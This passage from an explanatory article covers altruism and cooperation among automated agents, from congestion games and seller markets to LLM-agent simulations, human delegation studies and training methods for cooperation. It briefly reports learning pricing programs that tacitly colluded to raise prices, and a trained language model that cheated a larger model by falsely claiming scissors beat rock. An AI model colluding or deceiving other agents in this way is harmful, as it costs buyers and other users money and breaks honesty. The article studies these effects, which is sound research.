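His simplest example has three routes between the same two places. Route 1 always takes 2 units of time. Route 2 takes twice the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 1 if half of them do. Route 3 always takes 1.01. Half of the drivers can use only routes 1 and 2, and these are the ones who may be altruistic. (Brown sets route 3 at exactly 1, which leaves some drivers indifferent. The extra 0.01 breaks the tie.)

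| | Everyone selfish | Restricted half altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Share on route 1 | 0% | 50%, all altruists |
| Share on route 2 | 50.5% | 50%, all selfish |
| Share on route 3 | 49.5% | 0% |
| Average delay | 1.01 | 1.5 |

When the selfish half of the drivers are on route 2, an altruist who joined them would travel for 1 unit of time and add 1 unit of delay in total for the others. That equals the 2 units on route 1, and more traffic on route 2 would make joining worse, so the altruists take route 1.

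This calculation treats the other drivers' routes as fixed. If the altruists had stayed on route 2, nearly all the selfish drivers would have taken route 3, which is only 0.01 slower. By leaving, each altruist gives up 0.99 units of time to save a selfish driver 0.01. In the two-user resource, the selfish user took half of what the first user gave up, but here selfish drivers fill almost all the space the altruists leave.

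Selfish behaviour was already nearly ideal. The lowest possible average delay on these roads is 1.005, which occurs when the restricted drivers take route 2 and everyone else takes route 3.

The harm depends on the altruists being unable to use route 3. If they could use it, they would, because it takes 1.01 and they would delay nobody. The average would then fall to 1.005. A real fleet might be unable to use a road because its operator hasn't mapped it or a city doesn't allow automated vehicles there.

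Brown also worked out how bad such cases can get. The result covers series-parallel networks, which consist of single roads joined end to end or side by side, then joined again in the same ways. If delay depends on traffic raised to at most the power *p*, the perversity index is:

1 + *p* × (share of the smaller group)

With straight-line delays (*p* = 1), the index is 1.1 when 10% of drivers are altruists, 1.5 when half are, and 1.1 again when 90% are. It exceeds the 4/3 of the wholly selfish case whenever the smaller group makes up more than a third of the traffic. The gap widens as delays rise more steeply:

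| Highest power of traffic | Price of anarchy with selfish drivers | Perversity index when half are altruists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 3 |

The proof also shows that any increase in total delay falls on the altruists. Brown draws on a result by Sekar and colleagues that, in these networks, the presence of altruists never increases selfish drivers' total delay. With straight-line delays, an altruist takes at most twice as long as drivers would if all were selfish. If 10% of drivers are altruists who take twice as long and the other 90% are no slower, total delay rises by 10%, which matches the formula. When altruists are the majority, too few selfish drivers remain to do as much harm, and when everyone is altruistic, total delay is at its minimum.

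The passengers of an altruistic car lose time because of its choice, as they do when a car gives way at a crossing. A pedestrian at a crossing usually gains something noticeable, but on the three routes the passengers lose almost a full unit of time to save somebody else a hundredth of a unit.

These figures come from networks that Brown designed to be as bad as possible, so they don't show how often real roads do nearly as badly. The altruists are also somewhat naive, because an operator that foresaw how selfish drivers would respond would leave its cars on route 2. According to Brown, research on planners who direct only part of the traffic has found benefits on simple networks but less encouraging results on complex ones.

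The finding also applies to tolls. If a city charges each driver for the delay they cause others, a selfish driver who pays the toll will choose routes as an altruist would. But when some drivers ignore the tolls, the city has created the same mixed population and the same risk.

### When more altruists can only help

Altruists have a better record when everyone can use every route. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, studied players who each choose one of several parallel resources, such as roads or computers. The cost of each resource rises in a straight line with the number of players who use it. If a share *α* of the players are complete altruists and the rest are selfish, total cost is at most this many times the minimum:

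(4 − 2*α*) ÷ (3 − *α*)

The limit falls steadily from 4/3 when everyone is selfish to 1 when everyone is altruistic. Chen and colleagues also report a result by Caragiannis and colleagues for players who are all equally altruistic. If each player gives a weight of *α* to the total cost and 1 − *α* to their own, the limit is 4 ÷ (3 + *α*).

| Altruism (*α*) | Limit if this share are complete altruists | Limit if everyone is altruistic to this degree |
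|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 0.75 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Spreading altruism evenly gives the better guarantee, as it did in the fishery. That doesn't prove it gives better results, because the worst case with complete altruists might be less bad than the limit in the middle column.

Both limits assume that every player settles on a definite choice. Suppose instead that ten players choose at random among ten identical resources, and each player's cost is the number of players using the same resource, including themselves. The expected total cost is then 19, against 10 if each player had a resource to themselves. Altruism doesn't help, because when everybody else chooses at random, no resource is better than any other.

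Altruists can also get stuck when each player needs several resources at once. Chen and colleagues describe a game in which three players each choose between a direct route and a detour. Only the detours overlap. The total cost is 9 if everyone takes a direct route and 27 if everyone takes a detour. If one player then switches from a detour to a direct route, the total stays at 27 because the switch crowds roads that the other two are still using, so a complete altruist has no reason to switch.

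A selfish player switches, because doing so lowers that player's own cost from 9 to 8. The second player can then cut their cost from 9 to 5 by switching, and the third from 10 to 3, which brings the total down to 9. Altruists would have to switch together to get out of the original, worse arrangement.

More generally, in games with linear costs where players may need several resources, the worst stable outcome can cost up to 2.5 times the minimum if everyone is selfish and up to 3 times if everyone is fully altruistic. But the best stable outcome is guaranteed to cost the minimum if everyone is altruistic, compared with at most twice the minimum if everyone is selfish. Altruists can therefore gain much more by agreeing on a plan than by each adjusting on their own.

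A limit on the worst case doesn't guarantee that an extra altruist will help on a particular network. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove a guarantee of that kind. Turning selfish drivers into altruists never increases total delay, however few of them change, if the network meets three conditions:

- The network is series-parallel.
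- Altruistic and selfish drivers can use the same routes.
- Every possible route through the network is open.

The three-route example violates the second condition, and Hill and Brown give another that violates only the third. Drivers choose one of two roads for the first half of the trip and one of two for the second half, but one of the four combinations is closed. They can also take a bypass. If everyone is selfish, each trip takes 2 units of time. If half of the drivers become altruists, they use the bypass, which takes 3 units. The selfish drivers still need 2, so nobody gains and the average rises to 2.5.

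The first condition excludes many real street networks. A single cross-street linking two parallel routes halfway along violates it, and altruists can then increase total delay even if every driver can use every road. The theorem is therefore most useful for simple systems, such as a few parallel motorways or a set of interchangeable servers.

Even where the guarantee holds, the altruists themselves may not benefit. Under the three conditions, adding altruists never lengthens a selfish driver's trip and may shorten it, as at the river crossing. But an altruist, by definition, may choose a slower route when a faster one is available.

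### Cooperation between sellers

The two-user formula also describes a market. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and the price is 1 − *X*, where *X* is the total amount they sell. A seller who sells *x* earns *x* × (1 − *X*). Two selfish sellers therefore sell 1/3 each at a price of 1/3. If they cooperate and sell 1/4 each, the price rises to 1/2 and they both earn more.

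When two users take too much from a fishing ground, nobody gets the lost fish, but when two sellers push down the price by selling too much, buyers keep the money the sellers lose. The buyers' total gain, which is the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay, is *X*² ÷ 2 in this market.

| | Sellers earn | Buyers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers selfish (1/3 each) | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
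| One holds back (1/4 and 3/8) | 0.234 | 0.195 | 0.430 |
| Both hold back (1/4 each) | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

When both sellers hold back, they gain a total of 0.028 and buyers lose 0.097. When only one holds back, buyers still lose more than the two sellers gain together. If buyers count among the others, an agent that limits its principal's sales to help a rival therefore isn't cooperative in the sense used here, even though it behaves exactly like the restrained user of the fishing ground.

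The threat to stop cooperating can protect a cooperative agent from exploitation, but it can also keep prices high. If one seller keeps selling 1/4, the other can earn 0.141 instead of 0.125 by selling 3/8. If that ends cooperation for good, both earn 0.111 from then on. By the condition derived earlier for repeated games, cheating isn't profitable if the chance of another round is at least 53%.

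Pricing programs can learn to behave this way without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, but they learned to charge more than competing sellers would. When one program cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and prices then gradually climbed back. Those programs were much simpler than today's language-model agents, and a simulated market leaves out much of what real sellers face.

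Protecting a resource can also keep prices up. In the fishery that Dayanıklı and Laurière modelled, the price of fish falls as the catch rises, so the cooperative fishers hold back both to preserve the stock and to raise the price of each fish. The model doesn't count what buyers gain or lose. Buyers pay more while the fishers hold back, but they may be better off later if the stock would otherwise have collapsed.

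## Will people deploy agents that share?

If people choose whichever agent earns them the most, they will often end up with selfish agents, even when everyone would be better off with cooperative ones. Simulations of users who copy each other's choice of assistant mostly end this way, especially in large groups. But in experiments, people who set up an agent in advance have tended to make it more cooperative than they are themselves, although other people then treat such agents worse than they treat a person.

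### Choosing an agent instead of a move

Suppose two people each send an agent to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each can deploy an agent that always cooperates or one that always defects:

| | Other deploys a cooperative agent | Other deploys a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy a cooperative agent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Deploy a selfish agent** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

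These are the payoffs of the original game, so each person does better by deploying the selfish agent, whichever agent the other deploys. If both do so, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both deployed agents that share.

A wider choice of agents can change this. Suppose the agents will meet for ten rounds, and each person chooses between constant defection and tit-for-tat:

| | Other deploys tit-for-tat | Other deploys constant defection |
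|---|---|---|
| **Deploy tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Deploy constant defection** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Tit-for-tat now earns 16 points more than defection if the other person deploys it too, and 1 point less if they don't, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks there is more than a 1 in 17 chance that the other person will deploy it.

Deploying unconditional cooperators undermines this result, because a constant defector earns 50 from each of them while tit-for-tat earns only 30. People who deploy unconditional cooperators therefore give everyone else a reason to deploy selfish agents. Tit-for-tat also works less well in groups, where an agent usually can't punish one free rider without also punishing the other members.

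### Users who copy the highest earners

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulates this choice for a population of users. In the February 2026 version, the researchers asked six language models to write strategies for three 20-round games. Each prompt specified an attitude, either collective or exploitative, and left the model to interpret the word. The model described a plan, which then became a short program that cooperates or defects depending on what has happened so far. The researchers collected 512 strategies for each model and attitude. They expect people to use real assistants in a similar way, giving a general direction once and leaving the details to the agent.

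In a later version of the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for the public goods game under such instructions. A typical collective strategy cooperates in the first round, and again whenever at least half of the other players cooperated in the previous round. As that share falls below half, it cooperates less often, down to a quarter of the time when nobody else cooperated. The model's typical selfish strategy defects in the first two rounds and the last one. In the rounds between, it cooperates at most half the time in a group of four.

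In the February simulations, 512 users started evenly divided among the twelve combinations of model and attitude. Their agents played four games each, in random groups of 4 or 64. The 64 users who earned the most kept their choice. The rest copied someone else's, favouring users who had earned more, and about one in ten then made a random change. The researchers repeated this process for up to 200 generations, and ran the whole simulation 100 times for each game and group size.

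| Game | Group size | Attitude of the leading combination | Welfare at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 4 | Exploitative in all runs | 20% |
| Threshold game | 4 | Exploitative in all runs | 52% |
| Common-pool resource | 4 | Collective in all runs | 73% |
| Public good | 64 | Exploitative in all runs | 12% |
| Threshold game | 64 | Exploitative in all runs | 20% |
| Common-pool resource | 64 | Exploitative in all runs | 5% |

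(Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest. In groups of four, no combination of model and attitude ever reached three quarters of the population, so the leader there is only the largest of several.)

The rules of the common-pool game help explain why group size matters so much. When the stock is full, a restrained agent takes 2 units per round and a greedy one takes 4. If everyone is restrained, the stock refills completely and each agent ends with 40 units after 20 rounds. If everyone is greedy, the stock is gone after one round and each agent ends with 4. A single greedy agent among three that always hold back ends with about 46 units, because it depletes the stock it draws from. Among 63 such agents, it barely affects the stock and ends with about 79. A user who deploys a greedy agent instead of a restrained one therefore gains about 6 units in the group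 of four and about 39 in the group of 64.

### Are newer models worse for the group?

The researchers conclude that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. They filled each group with strategies from one model and varied how many were exploitative. In the common-pool game, groups using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most strategies were collective. Two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, did better without a collective majority. In the public goods game, groups of exploitative Claude strategies earned the minimum, while exploitative DeepSeek-R1 strategies still cooperated enough to do well.

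Part of this difference comes from how well the models followed instructions. Mistral wrote almost the same strategies whichever attitude the prompt asked for, so its groups did better partly because it failed to follow the instruction to exploit. The newer models were also better at following the kinder instruction. When every strategy was collective, only Claude's strategies achieved the highest possible total in the common-pool game at every group size. Six models are too few to separate the effect of age from the effects of size, training and maker. The researchers mention that reasoning may impair cooperation, but DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model too.

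Collective strategies could also fail by giving too much. In the threshold game, only half the group needs to contribute and any further contributions are wasted, so Claude and Gemini did best when about half of their strategies were collective. GPT-5 Mini did very badly in groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its strategies assumed a rota that nobody had agreed on and punished others for not following it.

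The later version tested Claude Haiku 4.5 against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, asked for "selfish" instead of "exploitative" strategies, and reported the average share of collective users. These figures come from runs in which each agent played 16 games per generation:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
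|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 63% | 10% | 4% |
| Threshold game | 19% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 54% | 90% | 20% | 14% |

Outcomes in small groups look much better here than in February, but those in large groups are still poor. Claude's exploitative strategies won nearly everywhere in February, but in the new public goods game with groups of 64, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini users made up 66% of the population and selfish Claude users 6%. So the effect of group size seems more reliable than any ranking of models. In small groups, a selfish instruction didn't always do much harm, because Gemini's selfish strategies were more likely than the other models' to start by cooperating.

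This all assumes that users can see what other people's agents earn. When the researchers made users follow earnings more closely, the share of collective users generally fell. Real users may follow them very loosely. Someone whose assistant leaves computing credits for others may never learn what they gave up. The researchers acknowledge leaving out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching.

### People who set up an agent in advance

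*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that people program automated vehicles to cooperate more than they would if they were driving themselves. The computerised experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch explains in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that he had expected the reverse, because earlier research on human intermediaries suggested that having a representative makes people more selfish. The researchers attribute the result to immediate selfish rewards being less noticeable to someone writing a program.

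Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, ran the catastrophe game that researchers later used to test language models. Groups that missed the target faced a 90% risk of loss. Some participants played for themselves. Others picked one of five ready-made agents, or configured their own, and then watched it play.

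| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six ready-made agents | 13 of 15 |
| Six agents that participants configured | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

With so few groups, chance could easily explain the advantage of acting through agents. Participants' choices of agent are more informative, because they paid for their agents' contributions with their own money, unlike the players in Hintze and Adami's simulation. Only 8% of those who configured an agent made one that never gave, and 31% made one that always gave a fair share. The largest group, 41%, chose an agent that gives when others fall short and holds back otherwise. Fernández Domingos and colleagues consider that approach mostly selfish, but it is useful in a game where one missing contribution can ruin everybody.

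They suggest that an agent works as a commitment because its owner can't give in to temptation or retaliate in anger once the game starts. Deciding early may matter more than having a machine. They cite another study by de Melo in which people who wrote down a move for every situation beforehand behaved as fairly as people who programmed an agent. If deciding early is what matters, users who watch their agent and overrule it would lose the benefit. Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

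The purpose of the agent matters too. The same researchers cite several studies in which people who designed agents for negotiation or trading made them more selfish, closer to game-theoretic strategies. People who hired a human to divide money for them also tended to pick whoever would give away the least. A negotiator's job is to get more from the other side, whereas everyone in the catastrophe game wants the group to succeed.

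None of these experiments reproduces the pressure in the simulations. Participants who configured an agent in the catastrophe game did so once, before seeing how other people's agents fared. A person might start with a generous agent and replace it after seeing a neighbour's greedy one earn more.

### People who meet somebody else's agent

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied how people treat someone whose decisions an AI may make. Their 2,905 main participants played five one-off games in which an early version of ChatGPT could decide for one of the two people, whose payment depended on the result. When participants knew that ChatGPT would decide instead of the other person, the share who trusted the other side with money fell from 74% to 62%, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56%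 to 49%.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the vehicle and catastrophe experiments measured how people instruct their own agents, whereas Dvorak and colleagues measured how people treat someone else's agent, which its owner did not program. Some owners answered seven questions about their personality to shape ChatGPT's decisions, but this made no difference to how others treated it. In the catastrophe game, groups of three people and three agents did no better than groups made up only of people, and participants also tended to underestimate what the agents gave.

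Petrova, reporting on the study by Dvorak and colleagues, writes that outcomes became worse for everyone involved. The paper itself found that average payoffs rose in several of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma, because ChatGPT always cooperated there. Most of the gain went to the other player. The payoffs were 8, 5, 3 and 1, so the cooperation rates give a rough idea of the split:

| Who decides | Principal expects | Other player expects | Total |
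|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, each cooperating 56% of the time | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| ChatGPT against a person who cooperates 49% of the time | 3.0 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The principal loses 1.4 units. Only about 0.3 of that comes from the other player treating the AI worse, and the rest comes from ChatGPT's tendency to cooperate with everyone.

People still let ChatGPT decide about 40% of the time when they had the choice, and slightly more often if the other player wouldn't find out. Convenience may have been a reason, because anyone who made their own decision had to write a justification for it. Players also received no results between games, so they couldn't learn how much they lost through ChatGPT's generosity. Users like these wouldn't put much pressure on developers to make agents selfish, at least until they saw their losses.

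### Do accommodating agents get worse deals?

The game in this experiment that most resembles a negotiation is the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 10 units and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. ChatGPT offered more than people did and accepted lower offers, so fewer proposals failed and the average payoff rose for both roles. An accommodating agent can therefore serve its user well when the alternative is no deal, but it does worse when the other side would have accepted less.

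ChatGPT was not always accommodating either. In the trust game, it often sent money as the first player, but as the second player it returned little of what it received, which favoured its own user.

These are single offers to strangers, which are very different from contract negotiations. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* mentions that AI agents made by Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart and close deals in days instead of weeks or months. Both sides may welcome the speed, but it doesn't show which side got the better price.

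### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) asked Americans about a much larger sacrifice. In one of its six online surveys, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for an automated car to kill its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, average approval of sacrificing the passenger was 23% when doing so would save only one pedestrian.

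Respondents approved of cars that minimise casualties but were less inclined to buy them. Those who imagined riding with a family member rated their likelihood of buying such a car at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In a further survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves.

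This is consistent with the finding that people program vehicles to be kinder than they are as drivers. That experiment compared programming with driving, whereas Bonnefon and colleagues compared what people want from their own car with what they want from everyone else's. A person can want their car to be more considerate than they are when driving, and want other people's cars to be more considerate still.

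A law could require every automated car to minimise casualties, even by sacrificing its passengers, but respondents were mostly against one. Their median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore lead to more deaths. Suppose automated cars would prevent 900 deaths a year, and the law would prevent another 10. If the law delayed the cars by one year, it would take 90 years to make up for the 900 deaths that the cars would have prevented.

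The surveys date from 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car, and they asked about rare situations in which someone was certain to die. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that attitudes might change. Passengers also don't always choose how their car drives. A robotaxi company sets one driving style for its whole fleet, as Waymo did when it made its cars more assertive.

### Loyalty to the user and limits on harm to others

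There is a good case for an agent that only serves its user, because users may never have agreed to share their resources. Users who discover how much they lose through this sharing may also switch to a more selfish product, and the generous agent would then no longer help anyone.

An agent's loyalty to its user also does little harm in an ordinary price negotiation, where the seller can have a loyal agent too. If the buyer's agent gets 100 dollars off, the buyer gains what the seller loses and the total stays the same. Conceding the 100 dollars wouldn't count as cooperative in the sense used here unless it saved a deal that would otherwise have failed.

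The argument for limits is much stronger when the user's gain is smaller than everyone else's loss. In the common-pool game with four agents, a single greedy agent gains about 6 units for its user, while the other three users lose about 51 in total. If all four users use greedy agents, each ends up with 4 units instead of 40. A limit that applied to all of their agents would be in every user's interest.

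The paper on the February simulations suggests that developers could use training or default instructions to bias their models towards collective welfare. It compares this to existing safety measures, which also make a model less useful to some users to protect others. But a developer who did this alone would face the same dilemma as the users, since people in the simulations abandon agents that earn less. Surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that a legal requirement could also put people off, although losing a few computing credits is much easier to accept than a car that might kill its passenger.

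An agent's loyalty to its user conflicts most with limits on harming others when the agent can't tell whether its restraint will do any good, as with the shared pool of credits. A user could reasonably refuse to deploy an agent that always holds back but accept one that holds back as long as the others do.

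## What protects a cooperative agent from exploitation?

A cooperative agent is hard to exploit if it stops giving to partners who take advantage of it, or if the rules around it make taking advantage unprofitable. Researchers have trained language models to be selective in this way, but only in small two-player games. Of the rules researchers have tried with language models, contracts and mediators raised cooperation the most, but both need someone to carry them out.

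### Adding others' rewards to the agent's own

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its actions with a number, called the reward, and making high-scoring actions more likely. An agent whose reward is its own payoff learns to defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The simplest way to change this is to count the other players' payoffs too, with some weight *w*:

reward = own payoff + *w* × (sum of the others' payoffs)

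With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent faces these rewards:

| | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | Cooperates if *w* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5 | 2/3 |
| Partner defects | 5*w* | 1 + *w* | 1/4 |

An agent that gives its partner's payoff full weight (*w* = 1) always cooperates, so a selfish partner gets 5 points every time and the agent gets nothing. A moderately altruistic agent can also reward the partners who exploit it. With *w* = 0.5, the agent defects against cooperators (for a weighted total of 5 instead of 4.5) and cooperates with defectors (2.5 instead of 1.5). This is because the agent gives up only 1 point to help a defector, who gains 4, but gives up 2 points to help a cooperator, who gains 3.

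Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace each payoff with its logarithm:

reward = log(own payoff) + *w* × (sum of the logs of the others' payoffs)

The agent values payoffs on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 point to 2 counts as much as going from 5 to 10, so it cares most about whoever has least, including itself. It cooperates with a cooperator if *w* is at least (log *T* − log *R*) ÷ (log *R* − log *S*), where *T*, *R* and *S* are the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator, cooperating together and cooperating alone.

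The formula works only with positive payoffs, because zero has no logarithm. With 1 added to every payoff in the example, the agent cooperates with cooperators once *w* reaches 0.29, but with defectors only once it reaches 0.63. Between those weights it cooperates only with cooperators, which never happens with the plain sum in this game. This protection depends on how one measures payoffs, though. With 10 added instead, the agent cooperates with defectors once *w* reaches 0.31, but with cooperators only once it reaches 0.55, so a moderately altruistic agent again favours defectors.

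Xu and colleagues tried both rewards in CleanUp, a simpler version of the river task that Guo and colleagues gave to language models. They trained seven small neural networks as agents, and each agent's reward gave full weight to the others' results. The group ate about 120 apples per game with the logarithmic reward and about 40 with the plain sum, where only two agents learned to harvest.

The plain sum reward counts the apples eaten, so its poor result was probably due to difficulty in training. When an agent is also rewarded for six others' apples, it is hard for it to learn the effect of its own actions. Xu and colleagues gave all seven agents the same kind of reward, so their results don't show how a fair agent would do among selfish ones.

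### Penalising unequal outcomes

In 1999, the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed that many people dislike both having less than others and having more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this idea into a reward for artificial agents:

reward = own payoff − envy × (average amount by which others are ahead) − guilt × (average amount by which others are behind)

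Researchers choose how much weight an agent gives to envy and guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a guilt weight of 0.5 scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 for exploiting a cooperator and 3 for cooperating, so it cooperates. Against a defector, it scores at most 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects. The agent is therefore safe from exploitation when it has a single partner whose move it can predict.

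A group can still exploit the agent. Suppose that in the earlier game, where five players hold 10 units each and the pot triples, two of the agent's partners give everything and two give nothing. If the agent gives nothing, it ends with 22 units, 10 more than each giver. Its average lead over its four partners is 5, so with a guilt weight of 0.9 and no envy it scores 22 − 4.5 = 17.5. If it gives everything, it ends with 18 units and feels no guilt, so it scores 18. It therefore gives everything, and each free rider ends with 28.

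An envy weight above 0.1 would stop the agent from giving, but the group would be worse off. If the two remaining givers have the same weights, they stop too, and the total falls from 110 to 50.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in early versions of the river and orchard tasks. Because agents earn rewards at different moments, each compared running totals of recent rewards. In the river task, guilt led two of the five agents to clean steadily, and the group ate many apples. But this required guilt in most of the group, and the researchers call their guilty agents "quite exploitable".

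In the orchard, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five could keep the trees alive by fining agents that took too much. Each fine took 1 point, the value of one apple, from the agent that imposed it and 50 points from its target. The apples lasted, but the group lost much of their value to fines. At the river, envy didn't help, because fining an agent for eating doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

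These large fines may explain why one enforcer was enough here, while Claude's agent couldn't stop the greediest picker in the newer orchard by freezing it. The 2018 agents also had all of training to learn that greed led to fines.

### Anticipating how partners will respond

An ordinary learning agent treats its partner as a fixed part of its environment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learns that defecting earns a higher reward in each round, but it doesn't learn that its own defections teach the partner to defect. Two such agents usually end up defecting against each other. Opponent shaping is a family of training methods that take the partner's response into account.

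*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes an early opponent-shaping method from 2018 called LOLA. A LOLA agent calculates how its current behaviour will change what its partner learns next, and two LOLA agents can arrive at tit-for-tat. But the agent has to know its partner's learning rule, and the calculation takes too much computing power for a language model.

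Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted a lighter method, Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. The method scores each action roughly like this:

score = own advantage + strength × (partner's advantage) × (sum of own recent advantages)

If the agent has been doing well, usually because its partner has cooperated, the sum is positive and training favours actions that help the partner. The sum turns negative when the agent has been doing badly, and training then favours actions that hurt the partner. The method works like the weight *w* in the plain sum, except that the weight changes with the partner's behaviour.

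Cooperating with a cooperator, for example, costs 2 points and gives the partner 3. At a weight of +1, that scores −2 + 3 = 1, so the agent learns to do it. Cooperating with a defector costs 1 and gives 4. At a weight of −1, that scores −1 − 4 = −5, so the agent learns not to. (For simplicity, these numbers compare cooperating with defecting instead of with the agent's average.)

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, on a game in which two players repeatedly split some coins. In each round, one player values a coin at 10 and the other at 1. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand belongs to the player who values the coins more. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. They do best together if they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take everything. Average earnings per round were:

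| Reward used in training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agent trained on the sum of both payoffs earned 10 points less by cooperating with a greedy partner than it would have by being greedy too. The greedy partner gained almost nothing, since two cooperators would have earned 49.9 each. An Advantage Alignment agent earned nearly as much as its greedy partner. That partner earned 30.0, whereas a second Advantage Alignment agent would have earned 41.6 in its place.

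A harder test is to train a new agent to beat a fixed one. The new agent learned to cooperate with a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, but it learned to cheat GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up its coins.

The protection left cooperative partners somewhat worse off. When paired with an agent that always cooperated, the Advantage Alignment agent got 44.9 points and its partner got 37.1, whereas two cooperators would have got 49.9 each. Two of the eight training runs also produced agents that were simply greedy. When the researchers tried the same settings on a model from another family, Olmo 3, its output became garbled.

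Shaping can also produce agents that exploit their partners. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained small language models to influence a partner that was still learning. The models steered the partner into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, but improved the result for both players in the stag hunt. How a shaping agent uses its influence depends on the game and on the agent's reward.

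However, two exploiters may restrain each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that trained with a varied pool of partners and had to work out who they were facing from how the partner played. This taught them to adapt during a game, and other agents then learned to extort them. When two extortionate agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

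### Four rules for selfish agents

A developer who trains an agent to be fair has no say over anyone else's agent. Rules can work even if every agent is selfish. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four of them, using six language models that they told to maximise their own points:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
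- **Reputation:** players meet a new partner each round and see that partner's last three rounds. In an extended version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players may let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone can read.
- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

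The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.

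The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means the payoff if everyone defects and 100% the payoff if everyone cooperates:

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public good | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
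| Extended reputation | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without any rule, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, this left it with an average of 0.72 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if all defect. When the game was repeated, it averaged 1.75, close to the average for all six models. Repetition therefore protected the most exploitable model well in that game, although contracts led to more cooperation overall.

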